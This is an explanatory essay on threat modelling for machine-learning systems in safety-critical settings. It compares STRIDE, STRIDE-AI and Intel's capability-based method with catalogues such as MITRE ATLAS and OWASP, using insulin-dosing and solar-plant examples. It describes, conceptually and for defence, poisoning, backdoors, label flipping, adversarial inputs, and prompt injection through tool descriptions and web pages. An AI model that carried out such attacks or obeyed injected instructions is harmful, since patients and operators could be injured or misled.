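# Finding threats for AI hazard analysis: STRIDE and asset-based modelling compared with catalogue lookup

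## Threats, hazards and two ways of listing threats

In safety engineering, analysts use hazard analysis to identify states a system could enter that would injure someone or do other serious harm. Threat modelling is the counterpart in computer security, where analysts study a design and list what an attacker could do to it. Systems that use machine learning to steer cars, read scans or set drug doses need both, because an attacker who changes such a system's inputs or computations can cause an accident. Analysts can list possible attacks by diagramming the system and examining each part, or by checking a published list of known attacks for those that apply.

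### Losses, hazards and threats

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a widely used method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from losses. A loss involves something that stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission or the secrecy of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough conditions. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't fully control. Separating hazards from losses helps identify what designers can do something about.

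Leveson and Thomas also warn against confusing a hazard with its causes. For example, a vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from obstacles is a hazard, and brake failure is one of its causes. An analyst who begins with the brakes may overlook other causes.

A threat is a cause in this sense, something an adversary could do to the system that would damage an asset. An asset is anything in or around the system worth protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists machine learning models and training data among its examples, alongside credit card data and intangible things like customer trust. The correctness of a model's output can be an asset too. Usage of these terms varies between security and safety. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's 2006 introduction to the technique, that the word "threat" is open to interpretation.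 The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes IEC 61508, the general international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, which defines a hazard more loosely as a potential source of harm. An attack could itself count as a hazard under that wording, but not under the narrower sense.

A system for managing diabetes shows how a threat can lead to a hazard and then to a loss. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a meter measures the patient's blood glucose, perhaps every five minutes, and sends the reading to a phone app. The app passes it to a machine learning model in the cloud, which predicts the insulin dose the patient needs. The model returns the dose to the app, which forwards it to an automatic pump or displays it for the patient to inject. The threat is that an attacker intercepts the Bluetooth link between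 meter and phone and alters the reading. The asset damaged is the accuracy of the reading. The model may then work as designed and still compute a dose for the wrong glucose level. The hazard is that the system delivers or recommends a dose that is wrong for the patient. The loss is the patient's injury or death, which may follow if nobody notices in time.

### Why hazard analysis needs a list of threats

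An analyst could have written down "wrong insulin dose" without thinking about attackers, because a faulty meter would cause it too. So what does a list of threats add?

Attackers undermine estimates of how likely a hazard is. Hernan and colleagues point out that engineers might dismiss a flaw with a one in a billion chance of showing itself at random, but an attacker can set up the precise conditions that trigger it. The chapter on IEC 61508 works through the consequences for a chemical reactor. An intruder can create a hazard by letting in too much reactant, which raises the temperature. An intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent. If the safety case assumed overheating once a year and it now happens daily, the existing analysis no longer holds. Finally, an intruder can block the temperature signals that should trigger an emergency shut-off. This last case is the most awkward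 for hazard analysts, who may have accepted a hazard because a safeguard was in place.

IEC 61508 requires analysts to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". Where such action is foreseeable, it recommends that they also carry out a security threats analysis. The standard does not cover medical devices such as the glucose system.

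STPA-Sec, the security version of Leveson and Thomas's method, shows where the list of threats is used. Analysts identify the losses, then the hazards, then the system's control actions, such as "deliver this dose". They then ask when each action would be unsafe, and set constraints to limit those circumstances. Hallajiyan and colleagues judge that medical device makers can manage the first three steps from what they know of their own product and of clinical practice, but that the last two require security expertise. If a threat isn't listed, the analysis therefore misses a cause of a hazard and probably a safeguard too. It can also miss a whole hazard, because work on causes sometimes reveals a dangerous state that nobody had written down.

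The gap looks real for machine learning devices. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined 15 of them and found 11 open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds the model bad input while it is in use. The possible consequences ranged from loss of sight to death. They matched the devices to known weaknesses in the cameras, phones and meters around them, so the figure reflects plausible routes of attack, not demonstrated attacks. Accidents already happen in a similar way, though. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events involving such devices in which over 80% of the reports concerned problems with acquiring data. They also read the public summaries that manufacturers file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For over 65% of the devices, the manufacturers either gave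 no information about how they had assessed security risks or used methods that Mitra and colleagues consider inadequate. Manufacturers may have done assessments that they left out of the summaries, but outsiders cannot check those.

Standards bodies have begun to address the link between security threats and safety. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft supporting the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act, has separate clauses on identifying assets, vulnerabilities and threats, and its introduction states that such threats can harm safety and health. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes planned international guidance on AI and functional safety whose scope includes the effect of security threats on safety. AI News reports that a standard from the European body ETSI requires threat modelling at the design stage, including for attacks specific to AI.

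### Drawing the system

Analysts who want to find threats in the system itself usually begin with a data flow diagram, which has four types of element. A rectangle stands for an external entity, meaning a person, device or service that exchanges data with the system but is outside the scope of the analysis. A circle stands for a process, which is a running program. Two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or database, and a one-way arrow stands for a data flow between any of the other elements.

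Analysts then add trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where data or control passes between parts trusted to different degrees, such as the public internet and a private network. Under Microsoft's guidance, data crossing such a line may need to be validated or blocked. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" part of the drawing, since trust depends on the task, and people who trust a dentist with their teeth probably wouldn't trust the same dentist with their spark plugs.

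From the app maker's point of view, the glucose system has three external entities (the patient, the meter and the pump), two processes (the app and the model in the cloud) and one data store, which holds past readings on the phone. Seven arrows join them: meter to app, app to store and back, app to model and back, app to pump, and app to patient. One trust boundary crosses the Bluetooth link and another the connection to the cloud.

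This drawing covers only the system in use, so it leaves out the data that trained the model, and an analyst who works from it will not ask about that data. Hernan and colleagues show a similar omission in their own example, a company's sales database. Their first diagram showed data going into the database but nobody reading it, because the customer had never mentioned any readers. Their rule of thumb is that every data store should have someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it.

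### STRIDE

STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat categories, gives the analyst questions to ask about the finished diagram. Each category is the violation of one property that a secure system should have. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) presents the version that Shostack used to teach Microsoft's product teams. Those teams had earlier tried to find threats by brainstorming over their diagrams, and he found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

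| Category | Property violated | What the adversary does | Example from Shostack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonates someone or something else | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifies data or code | Changing a packet as it crosses a local network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies having performed an action | "I didn't send that email" |
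| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposes information to someone with no right to see it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denies or degrades service to users | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gains capabilities without permission | Going from limited user to administrator |

Not every category makes sense for every element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, reproduces the standard table of category and element pairs for analysts to consider.

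| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X |

Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* adds repudiation to the threats for data stores, mainly because of logs, which an attacker may flood to hide what happened.

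For the glucose system the table yields 42 questions: two for each of the three external entities, six for each process, three for the store and three for each of the seven flows. Tampering with the flow from meter to app produces the altered reading. Spoofing the meter means that a rogue device sends the app invented readings. Denial of service on the flow from model to app means that no dose arrives, which may also be dangerous. Information disclosure from the store lets a stranger read the patient's history, which is a loss of privacy but does not lead directly to a wrong dose. Some of the 42 answers will be far more useful to a hazard analyst than others.

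The categories are also very general. To get from "tampering with a data flow" to a particular attack, analysts can use threat trees, which are stored hierarchies of the concrete ways one kind of threat can come about. Scandariato and colleagues count 12 of them in the reference book on STRIDE. Hernan and colleagues had already gone through the whole diagram of their sales database when they used the tree for tampering with a data flow. It led them to ask about defences against replay, in which someone sends a genuine message a second time. They then saw a threat they had missed, that a salesman competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. Full STRIDE therefore includes a small catalogue, which makes the two ways of listing threats less distinct.

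*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) describes two ways for analysts to cover the diagram. In STRIDE-per-element, they apply the table above to each component separately. In STRIDE-per-interaction, they examine each exchange as a unit consisting of an origin, a destination and what passes between them. In the paper's example, a household sensor sends sensitive data to a gateway. If the gateway keeps no log, it can later deny having received the data, so the interaction creates a repudiation threat. Per-interaction analysis uses a larger table, and Shostack considers it too complex to attempt without a reference chart. The reason to use it is that some threats exist only between components. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet show that components which individually resist spoofing will still resist it when combined into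 a larger system.

### Attacks on machine learning

Microsoft developed STRIDE for conventional software. Machine learning systems also face attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the main ones.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for example by inserting malicious records into the training data. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a square of white pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted. With adversarial inputs, the attacker modifies what a trained model receives so that it errs, as when small changes to an image make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection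 applies to systems built on language models, which receive the developer's instructions and outside text in a single prompt. The attacker plants instructions in the outside text. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text is in something the system reads, such as a web page.

Other attacks extract information. Model theft, or model extraction, recovers details of a model's design or parameters, and membership inference determines whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Neither changes the model's output, so neither endangers a patient or driver by itself. A stolen model can still matter for safety, because the attacker can test adversarial inputs on the copy until one works. Mitra and colleagues summarise the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices as covering poisoning, model theft and evasion (the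 use of adversarial inputs), and problems such as bias and performance drift that can also arise without an attacker.

Some of these attacks don't fit neatly into the STRIDE table. When someone alters a real stop sign, every data flow in the car still accurately carries what the camera saw. An analyst might file the attack under tampering or spoofing, but the choice hardly matters, and Hernan and colleagues tell their readers not to worry about such labels. It matters much more whether the table would have led the analyst to think of the attack.

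### The two methods

System-based enumeration means listing threats by examining each asset, element or flow of the particular system. STRIDE is the best-known way to do it. Catalogue lookup means checking whether each entry in a published list, such as MITRE ATLAS, applies to the system. In the glucose system, an analyst using system-based enumeration would reach the Bluetooth link and ask what tampering there would do. An analyst using catalogue lookup would reach an entry on manipulated inputs and look for places where someone could manipulate the system's inputs.

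Both analysts may list the same altered reading, but they can miss different threats. An analyst who works from the diagram may see the model there and not think of a backdoor, never having heard of one. Microsoft cautions that STRIDE may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. An analyst who works from a catalogue will find the backdoor listed, but may never notice that in this product the phone accepts readings from any meter within range. Any gaps in the list carry over into the hazard analysis. For hazard analysts, the choice between methods therefore depends on which gives the more complete list of the threats that could lead to a hazard.

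## The case for starting from the system and its assets

The main argument for starting from the system is that threats depend on its design. For example, whether someone can alter a glucose reading depends on how the phone recognises the meter, and the people who compile published threat lists have never seen either device. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* therefore advises teams to start from the threats "in your particular case, rather than just following a checklist".

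*ISADM* (2025) illustrates the point with the theft from Bangladesh Bank, in which attackers reached the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The bank's analysts could have learned from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, that the Lazarus hacking group had used malware against SWIFT systems before and that attackers often use stolen credentials, but not that their own SWIFT server had no firewall. The paper also criticises STRIDE used alone, which would have produced categories such as phishing and malware without showing that phishing is how attackers usually get into banks. Because this analysis was made in hindsight, it does not test the argument.

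Analysts can see from a design where an attack could happen, but not always how an attacker would carry it out. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), which concerns cars, makes this criticism of STRIDE. Analysts also depend on whoever drew the diagram, since a mistake in the drawing carries over into the list of threats. *TRACE* (2026) lists this dependence among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses, along with the number of threats that a large diagram produces.

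### Software or assets first

People who start from the system disagree about where in the system to begin. In *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, Shostack distinguishes between threat modelling centred on assets, on software and on attackers, and he prefers to centre it on software. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (2014), he objects that there is "no direct line from assets to threats", because an analyst with a list of assets still needs a method for working out what could happen to them.

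His example is a retail bank. The obvious asset is money, which moves only in the general ledger. But almost every system the bank runs has some access to the ledger, from the website that shows balances to the programs that calculate tax. An analyst who traces every route to the money ends up with a model of the software. This takes more work than modelling the software directly, because people who understand the business processes have to help. In *Assets, Again*, Shostack adds that the word "asset" is vague. He would rather ask what the team is working on and leave everything else to the teams responsible for it.

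Shostack was replying to a reviewer, Gunnar Peterson, who thought that a bank or a healthcare company would do better to start with assets, because more of the organisation can take part and it is easier to connect a threat to its effect on the business. Shostack accepts that assets help make this connection, but in his experience assets come up after someone has found a problem in the software.

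Hazard analysts seem closer to Peterson's position. They begin with losses and need to connect each threat to one. They also can't leave the infrastructure to another team if an attack on it could injure a patient. But Shostack's first objection still applies to them, because they need a way to get from an asset to a threat.

### STRIDE-AI step by step

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), proposed one for machine learning, and they extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). (*STRIDE-AI* (2026) presents a different method, for generative AI, under the same name.)

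Mauri and Damiani begin with the life cycle of a model. Developers set requirements, gather and prepare data, train the model, tune it, deploy it, and then monitor and retrain it. Each stage produces or uses assets, which they sort into six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. An analyst who follows the life cycle reaches the training data, which was missing from the drawing of the deployed glucose system. The 2022 paper works through 18 assets from three of the groups: eight kinds of data, six parts of the model and four artefacts, such as the hardware design. It does not work through actors, processes and tools in the same way, so it gives less help with threats such as a bribed labeller.

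The next steps come from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that began in the military and spread to aerospace and manufacturing. A failure mode is a way an asset can fail to serve its purpose.

1. The people responsible for an asset list its functions. They ask what the asset is supposed to do and what it must not do.
2. Analysts write down what each function needs in order to work, including functions of other assets. This links the assets into a network.
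3. They look for defects that could impair each function, and record causes or effects. The questions include what has gone wrong with the asset in the past, how someone could misuse it, and what could go wrong where it meets other assets.
4. Security analysts map the failure modes to threats.

The network in the second step should help analysts find threats that exist only between components. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that STRIDE could miss these threats on a power-grid testbed.

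Validation data, the labelled examples developers use to check a model during training, illustrates how the steps fit together. Its function is to give an unbiased measure of the model's error, and developers often stop training when that error rises too far. If someone alters even one example, the measured error may rise for no good reason and training may end early. That damages the data's integrity and availability, so the corresponding threats are tampering and denial of service. Mauri and Damiani cite research in which attackers cut training short by changing a small fraction of the validation set. A glucose model whose training was cut short this way could recommend wrong doses even though nobody had touched its readings.

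An analyst gets from a failure mode to a threat by asking which security property the failure violates. Mauri and Damiani adapted the six properties behind STRIDE to machine learning.

| Property | Meaning for machine learning | Threat if violated |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anyone can verify that the model produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information anywhere in the life cycle | Tampering |
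| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Use of the model exposes only its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

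The definition of availability has changed the most. Engineers usually call a service available if it responds, but under the new definition, a model that responds promptly with nonsense is unavailable. This suits hazard analysis, because an insulin model that keeps recommending useless doses may be more dangerous than one that stops responding.

Confidentiality can also be defined more exactly for training data. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Replace any one entry *e* with a random entry *r* to get the set *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, and train a second model *F*′ on that. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* in use can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F*′. A nearest-neighbour model fails this test badly. It classifies each new item by copying the label of the most similar training item, so whoever deploys the model also hands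 over the training set.

The mapping is a matter of judgement, and in places it is inconsistent. For raw data, the 2022 table lists authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorization but omits integrity, even though the same row describes an attack that stealthily modifies raw data. An analyst who relied on the listed properties would not consider tampering with raw data, and tampering with readings is the most direct route to a wrong insulin dose. Mauri and Damiani do include integrity for raw data when they analyse a real system.

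### Signed readings and unsigned labels

That system belongs to Lightsource, a European renewable energy company. It predicts hardware failures at solar plants so that staff can maintain equipment before the power goes off. Sensors at each plant send measurements such as voltage and current to a data logger, a network card that holds its own cryptographic keys. The logger signs each item and forwards it to the company's platform for pre-processing. The company then sends the data to TOREADOR, a separate platform from an EU research project. TOREADOR trains the model, later runs it, and returns the predictions to Lightsource, where employees view them on a dashboard and plan maintenance.

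One of the assets, the stream of training data, counts as labelled data. According to the table for that category, it needs authenticity and integrity, and the threats to it are spoofing and tampering. A spoofing attacker would pose as TOREADOR to Lightsource, or as Lightsource to TOREADOR. For tampering, Mauri and Damiani draw a threat tree with two branches. In one, the attacker injects invented items with random or chosen labels. In the other, the attacker flips the labels of genuine items, so readings from a failing component might be labelled "normal".

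Mauri and Damiani delete the injection branch because the loggers sign their data, and an invented item would have no valid signature. They keep the branch for label flipping. A logger signs each reading at the plant, but Lightsource adds the label later, on its own platform, just before it sends the training set to TOREADOR, so the signature doesn't cover the label. An attacker on that platform could flip thousands of labels and every signature would still be valid. The model might then learn to treat signs of failure as normal, and a plant could lose power without warning.

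An analyst working from a catalogue could miss this. An entry on poisoned training data clearly applies to this system, but the analyst might ask about defences, learn that the loggers sign the data, and reasonably mark the threat as handled. The mistake is in the order of two steps at this particular company, which no published entry contains. The analyst has to learn the order from a diagram or an equivalent description of the design.

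The diagram has to be drawn carefully, because showing collection and labelling as a single "data preparation" process would have hidden the gap between them. The diagram also doesn't supply the idea of flipping labels, which was already familiar from research on poisoning. The solar plant example therefore supports the fairly specific claim that analysts need the design to tell whether a known attack gets past an existing defence.

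They also need to know what the defence relies on. The teaching slides *STRIDE AI*, which use the same plant, describe adding a control as pruning the threat tree. Analysts who delete the injection branch are assuming that TOREADOR checks the signatures, that pre-processing leaves them intact and that the loggers' keys stay secret. In one threat on the slides, an attacker gets physical access to the part of a logger that holds its key and steals the key. The slides class this as theft of data, but the thief could presumably sign invented readings too, and the analysts would then have to restore the deleted branch.

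In the 2022 paper, Mauri and Damiani give their highest rating to a threat against the trained model. Someone with access to TOREADOR could make the model run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which would double the time it takes. Its predictions would then arrive out of date, which could be as bad as having none. This threat scores 5.2 out of 10, against 4.4 for tampering with the training data and 4.0 for spoofing. Each score is the average of five ratings, such as likely damage and ease of attack. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, so the differences between the scores probably mean little.

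The 2021 paper pairs nine assets at the plant with 26 threats, none of which is information disclosure, although the slides list theft of training data by eavesdropping. The properties listed for the model's parameters vary even more. In the 2021 case they are integrity and non-repudiation, while the general table of 2022 gives confidentiality, availability and authorization. The two lists have no property in common, although an analyst using the later table would still reach tampering through a separate row for trained models. STRIDE-AI therefore gives analysts a way to get from assets to threats, which answers Shostack's objection, but two analysts who follow it may well produce different lists.

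Working from the system and its assets to the threats is also a long process. Messas (2024), in *sAIfe*, argues that developers often skip threat modelling because the existing methods take too much time and expertise. Messas applied STRIDE-AI to another machine learning application and compared it with a lighter method of Messas's own. Messas found advantages in the new method, which is unsurprising from its designer. But the method is lighter partly because it supplies a ready-made set of threats and remedies for each part of the system, which is a small catalogue.

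### Starting from vulnerabilities

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), all at Intel, want to spare analysts from going back over a product every time someone publishes a new attack. They say that an analyst using ATLAS takes an attack, follows it step by step, and looks in the product for a vulnerability that would make each step possible. They call this top-down analysis.

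Their own method reverses the order. Analysts start with the vulnerabilities they have found in the product through ordinary security analysis. For each one, they ask which AI assets an attacker could affect through it and how. Finally, they ask which attacks this makes possible.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of those checks, and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate). They also divide confidentiality and integrity into finer degrees, giving nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset.

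| Kind of access | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect all of it; inspect part of it; infer its properties indirectly; observe when the system uses it |
| Writing | Make arbitrary changes; make limited changes; influence it through something else; contribute data without reading the rest |
| Availability | Withhold it |

An attacker's ability to contribute data matters particularly in AI. In one kind of indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls the description of a tool that a language model can use, and can use it to add instructions to the prompt without being able to read or edit the user's request. Similarly, an attacker who supplies one source of training data can poison a model without seeing the rest of the dataset.

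Capabilities usually get weaker as they spread from one asset to another. Someone who can rewrite a tool description can only contribute to the whole prompt, and someone who can rewrite a training set can only influence the model. A strong capability over an asset generally includes the weaker ones over that asset, so an attacker who can make limited changes to a dataset can also contribute to it.

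The analysis has two parts. In the first, analysts go through each stage of the life cycle and record every capability an attacker could gain over each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the result the adversary's footprint. If the product uses a model or dataset from another company, the analysts may be unable to inspect how that company made it, so they write down what they assume about it and why. They might point to records of where the data came from, or to the producer's reputation. Reputation is a weak reason to rule out a hazard, but writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it.

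In the second part, analysts compare the footprint with a knowledge base of attacks, which lists the minimum capabilities each attack requires. An attack is in scope when, for every requirement, the footprint contains a capability over the same asset that is at least as strong.

Their main example is a backdoor attack by an advertiser who wants to get racist ads past an image classifier that filters them out. The advertiser needs to add images with a hidden pattern to the training set, labelled as acceptable, and then make limited changes to the ads so that they contain the same pattern. Both steps are necessary, so an advertiser who has poisoned the data but can't afford the ad space gains nothing from the backdoor.

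For the solar plant, the same test shows fairly precisely which attacks are in scope. Labels are part of the dataset, so an attacker who can rewrite them can make limited changes to it, which is more access to the training data than a backdoor requires. But the attacker must also put the backdoor's pattern into live readings. If TOREADOR checks the loggers' signatures on those readings, the attacker would have to interfere with a sensor or steal a key. If neither is in the footprint, the backdoor is out of scope. Label flipping that only makes the model worse requires nothing beyond the training data, so it stays in scope.

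This division of labour lets a hardware specialist contribute without knowing anything about attacks on AI. A specialist who discovers that an attacker can briefly alter a model's weights while it is running records that capability, and the knowledge base links it to an attack that makes the model err. The defence also doesn't have to be at the original vulnerability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that engineers could guard a self-driving car against a backdoor by checking the model's output against another source, such as a laser sensor. Hazard analysts would recognise this check as an ordinary safeguard.

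### Does this scale better?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues claim that their method scales better as the number of attacks grows, because analysts can reuse a product's footprint. Simple arithmetic supports this claim. Suppose a company has ten products and a list of 100 attacks. Working top-down, its analysts must make 1,000 assessments, each requiring someone who understands both the attack and the product. Working from assets, they prepare ten footprints, break the 100 attacks down into requirements, and leave the 1,000 comparisons to software, such as the engine Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built. Each new attack then means ten more assessments for analysts working top-down, but only one more attack to break down for those working from assets.

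However, the units of work aren't equal. Building a footprint that covers every stage of a product's life cycle is a large job, and analysts must revise the footprint when the product changes. For a company with one product and a short list of attacks, the footprint might well take more work than it saves.

Some new attacks will also depend on a distinction that nobody recorded, as with the slowed-down model at the solar plant. The nine capabilities include withholding an output but not delaying it, so an analyst who had noted that nobody could withhold the predictions would have to go back and check whether anybody could delay them.

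Someone also has to build the knowledge base by noticing, understanding and breaking down each attack that researchers publish, and the result is a catalogue. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are building one, and they suggest that ATLAS could add the same information to its entries. They call the two approaches complementary and expect defenders to benefit most from using both. The analysis of the product scales, but analysts need published attacks as much as before.

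The saving is plausible, particularly for a company with many products, but nobody has yet shown how large it is. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to a system that answers questions from a company's documents and to an agent that writes code, but they don't measure the effort or count the threats they missed in either case.

### Attacks change, but so do lists and assets

Mauri and Damiani contrast their method with work that offers "a static taxonomy of adversarial actions", and they cite ATLAS as an example. "Static" doesn't fit ATLAS well, because it has grown. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when its website opened in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021), and 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE's *Updates*, 2025). A later version has 97 and 58, according to the *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* from ThreatConnect, a security vendor.

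MITRE can also list a technique before criminals use it. One of its grades of evidence covers techniques that have been shown to work only in a research or academic setting. MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and invited others to help extend the list.

The criticism that lists are static is right in a narrower sense, because a list can include only attacks that someone has already discovered and described, and it doesn't change between releases. An analyst who checked a product against ATLAS in June 2021 went through fewer than a third as many techniques as the later version contains, so that analysis is badly out of date unless somebody has repeated it. The growth of ATLAS is good evidence both that lists get updated and that attacks multiply.

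At the level of broad types, assets do seem to have changed more slowly than attack techniques. In 2021 Mauri and Damiani listed raw data, labelled data, parameters, hyper-parameters and inferences, among others. All five fit within the eight types that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set out in 2025. The tool descriptions that agents rely on fit under inputs as a new component, so they didn't require a new type. Over roughly the same period, the number of techniques in ATLAS more than doubled.

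Broad categories are easier to keep stable, though, and researchers don't agree on which categories to use. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. It puts models, datasets and passwords together in the data layer, and it counts servers and data centres as assets, which the eight types do not. Mauri and Damiani's scheme has a group for people, which the eight types also lack. An analyst using their scheme might think of the bribed labeller straight away, while one using the eight types would do so only after asking who could change the dataset. Mauri and Damiani say that identifying assets must be an "ongoing task" that keeps pace with the technology.

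Methods that organise threats by asset often take the threats themselves from published work. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), a thesis from Tartu, derives 13 classes of attack with 24 variants from a review of 45 publications, then maps them to assets.

An analyst also can't find every failure by studying the system. Mauri and Damiani concede that it is infeasible to list every way a machine learning system can fail, at least at the first attempt, because that would mean considering all possible inputs and outputs. An engineer can list most of the ways a valve might fail. An analyst can also note that a model that reads scans might give the wrong answer, but nobody can go through all the images that would cause it. Mauri and Damiani propose repeating the analysis and updating the failure modes with new information about the system and the latest research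 on weaknesses. Analysts who do this will have to read much of the same research as the people who maintain ATLAS.

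## The case for starting from a catalogue

The main argument for starting from a catalogue is that its maintainers have already read the research on attacks, so each analyst doesn't have to. Someone drawing a diagram of the glucose system is unlikely to reinvent an attack that specialists took years to find, but with a catalogue they only have to recognise that the attack could work there.

### What the catalogues contain

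Analysts can choose from several catalogues. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes one top ten list for machine learning and another for applications built on language models. NIST AI 100-2, a reference document by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards institute, defines classes of attack. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, published a list of risks for machine learning in 2020 and one for large language models in 2024.

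| Catalogue | Edition | Entries | Arrangement | How an entry gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | July 2026 | 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques | By what the attacker is trying to achieve | Evidence from research, a demonstration or a real incident |
| OWASP, language model applications | August 2026 | 10 | By rank | Community vote, compared with incident data |
| OWASP, machine learning | 2023 draft | 10 | By rank | Contributors' judgement |
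| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | A few broad classes, with named attacks in each | By type of system, stage of life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Published research |
| Berryville, machine learning | 2020 | 78 | By component of a generic system | Examination of that system |
| Berryville, large language models | 2024 | 81 | By component of a generic system | Examination of that system |

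ATLAS is by far the most detailed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups the techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, explains that 14 of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to the AI model and preparing an attack on it, perhaps by training a copy to practise on.

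Each technique's entry lists a description, dates, the kinds of system it concerns and a grade of evidence. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By May 2026, ATLAS also contained 57 case studies showing how attackers or researchers combined several techniques. In one, researchers downloaded a large public dataset of web addresses, found that some of the domains had expired, and bought them. They could then have sent poisoned data to anyone who downloaded the dataset. They only counted the requests those domains received, but showed that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data would be enough for an attack to succeed.

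Many ATLAS entries aren't threats in the sense used here, because they don't damage an asset. Of the 101 techniques, 18 cover only researching the target, for example by reading its technical blog, or gathering tools and accounts. Only nine come under "impact", the tactic for disrupting or corrupting AI systems and data. A hazard analyst therefore has to work out how something like a stolen password could lead to the system doing something dangerous. The case studies help, since MITRE records which step led to which.

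The OWASP lists are shorter and less formal. OWASP (2026) describes its language model list as a guide to the most critical risks for readers from developers to heads of security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system too much freedom to act. The list also includes poisoning and unbounded consumption, in which requests use up computing resources. The glucose system has no language model, so its analysts would do better with OWASP's machine learning list, which begins with input manipulation and data poisoning.

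Berryville's researchers compiled their first list by drawing a generic machine learning system and asking what could go wrong with each part, rather than by collecting attacks. The system had nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs. They identified 78 risks and chose a top ten. Adversarial inputs came first, but the ten also include problems that can arise without an attacker, such as overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

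A catalogue can therefore be the stored result of a system analysis. An analyst who looks up the Berryville risks is reusing somebody else's diagram of a typical system. That works well for the parts that system shares with the one being analysed. It won't help with a step the typical system lacks, such as the solar company's signing of its data before labelling it.

### How to look up an entry

The analyst takes a catalogue entry and works out what an attacker would need to carry it out. The analyst then checks each need against the system and records whether the entry applies and why. The first step takes most of the skill, because ATLAS describes its techniques in prose and doesn't list their preconditions.

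"Evade AI Model" is a good entry to try on the glucose system. MITRE describes it as crafting data that prevents a model from correctly identifying what the data contains. An attacker needs a way to get data to the model, a way to find data that will mislead it, and a way past any checks. The Bluetooth link between meter and phone gives the attacker access. A false glucose reading will mislead the model without special crafting. If the app rejects only impossible readings, a plausible false one will get through, and the entry applies.

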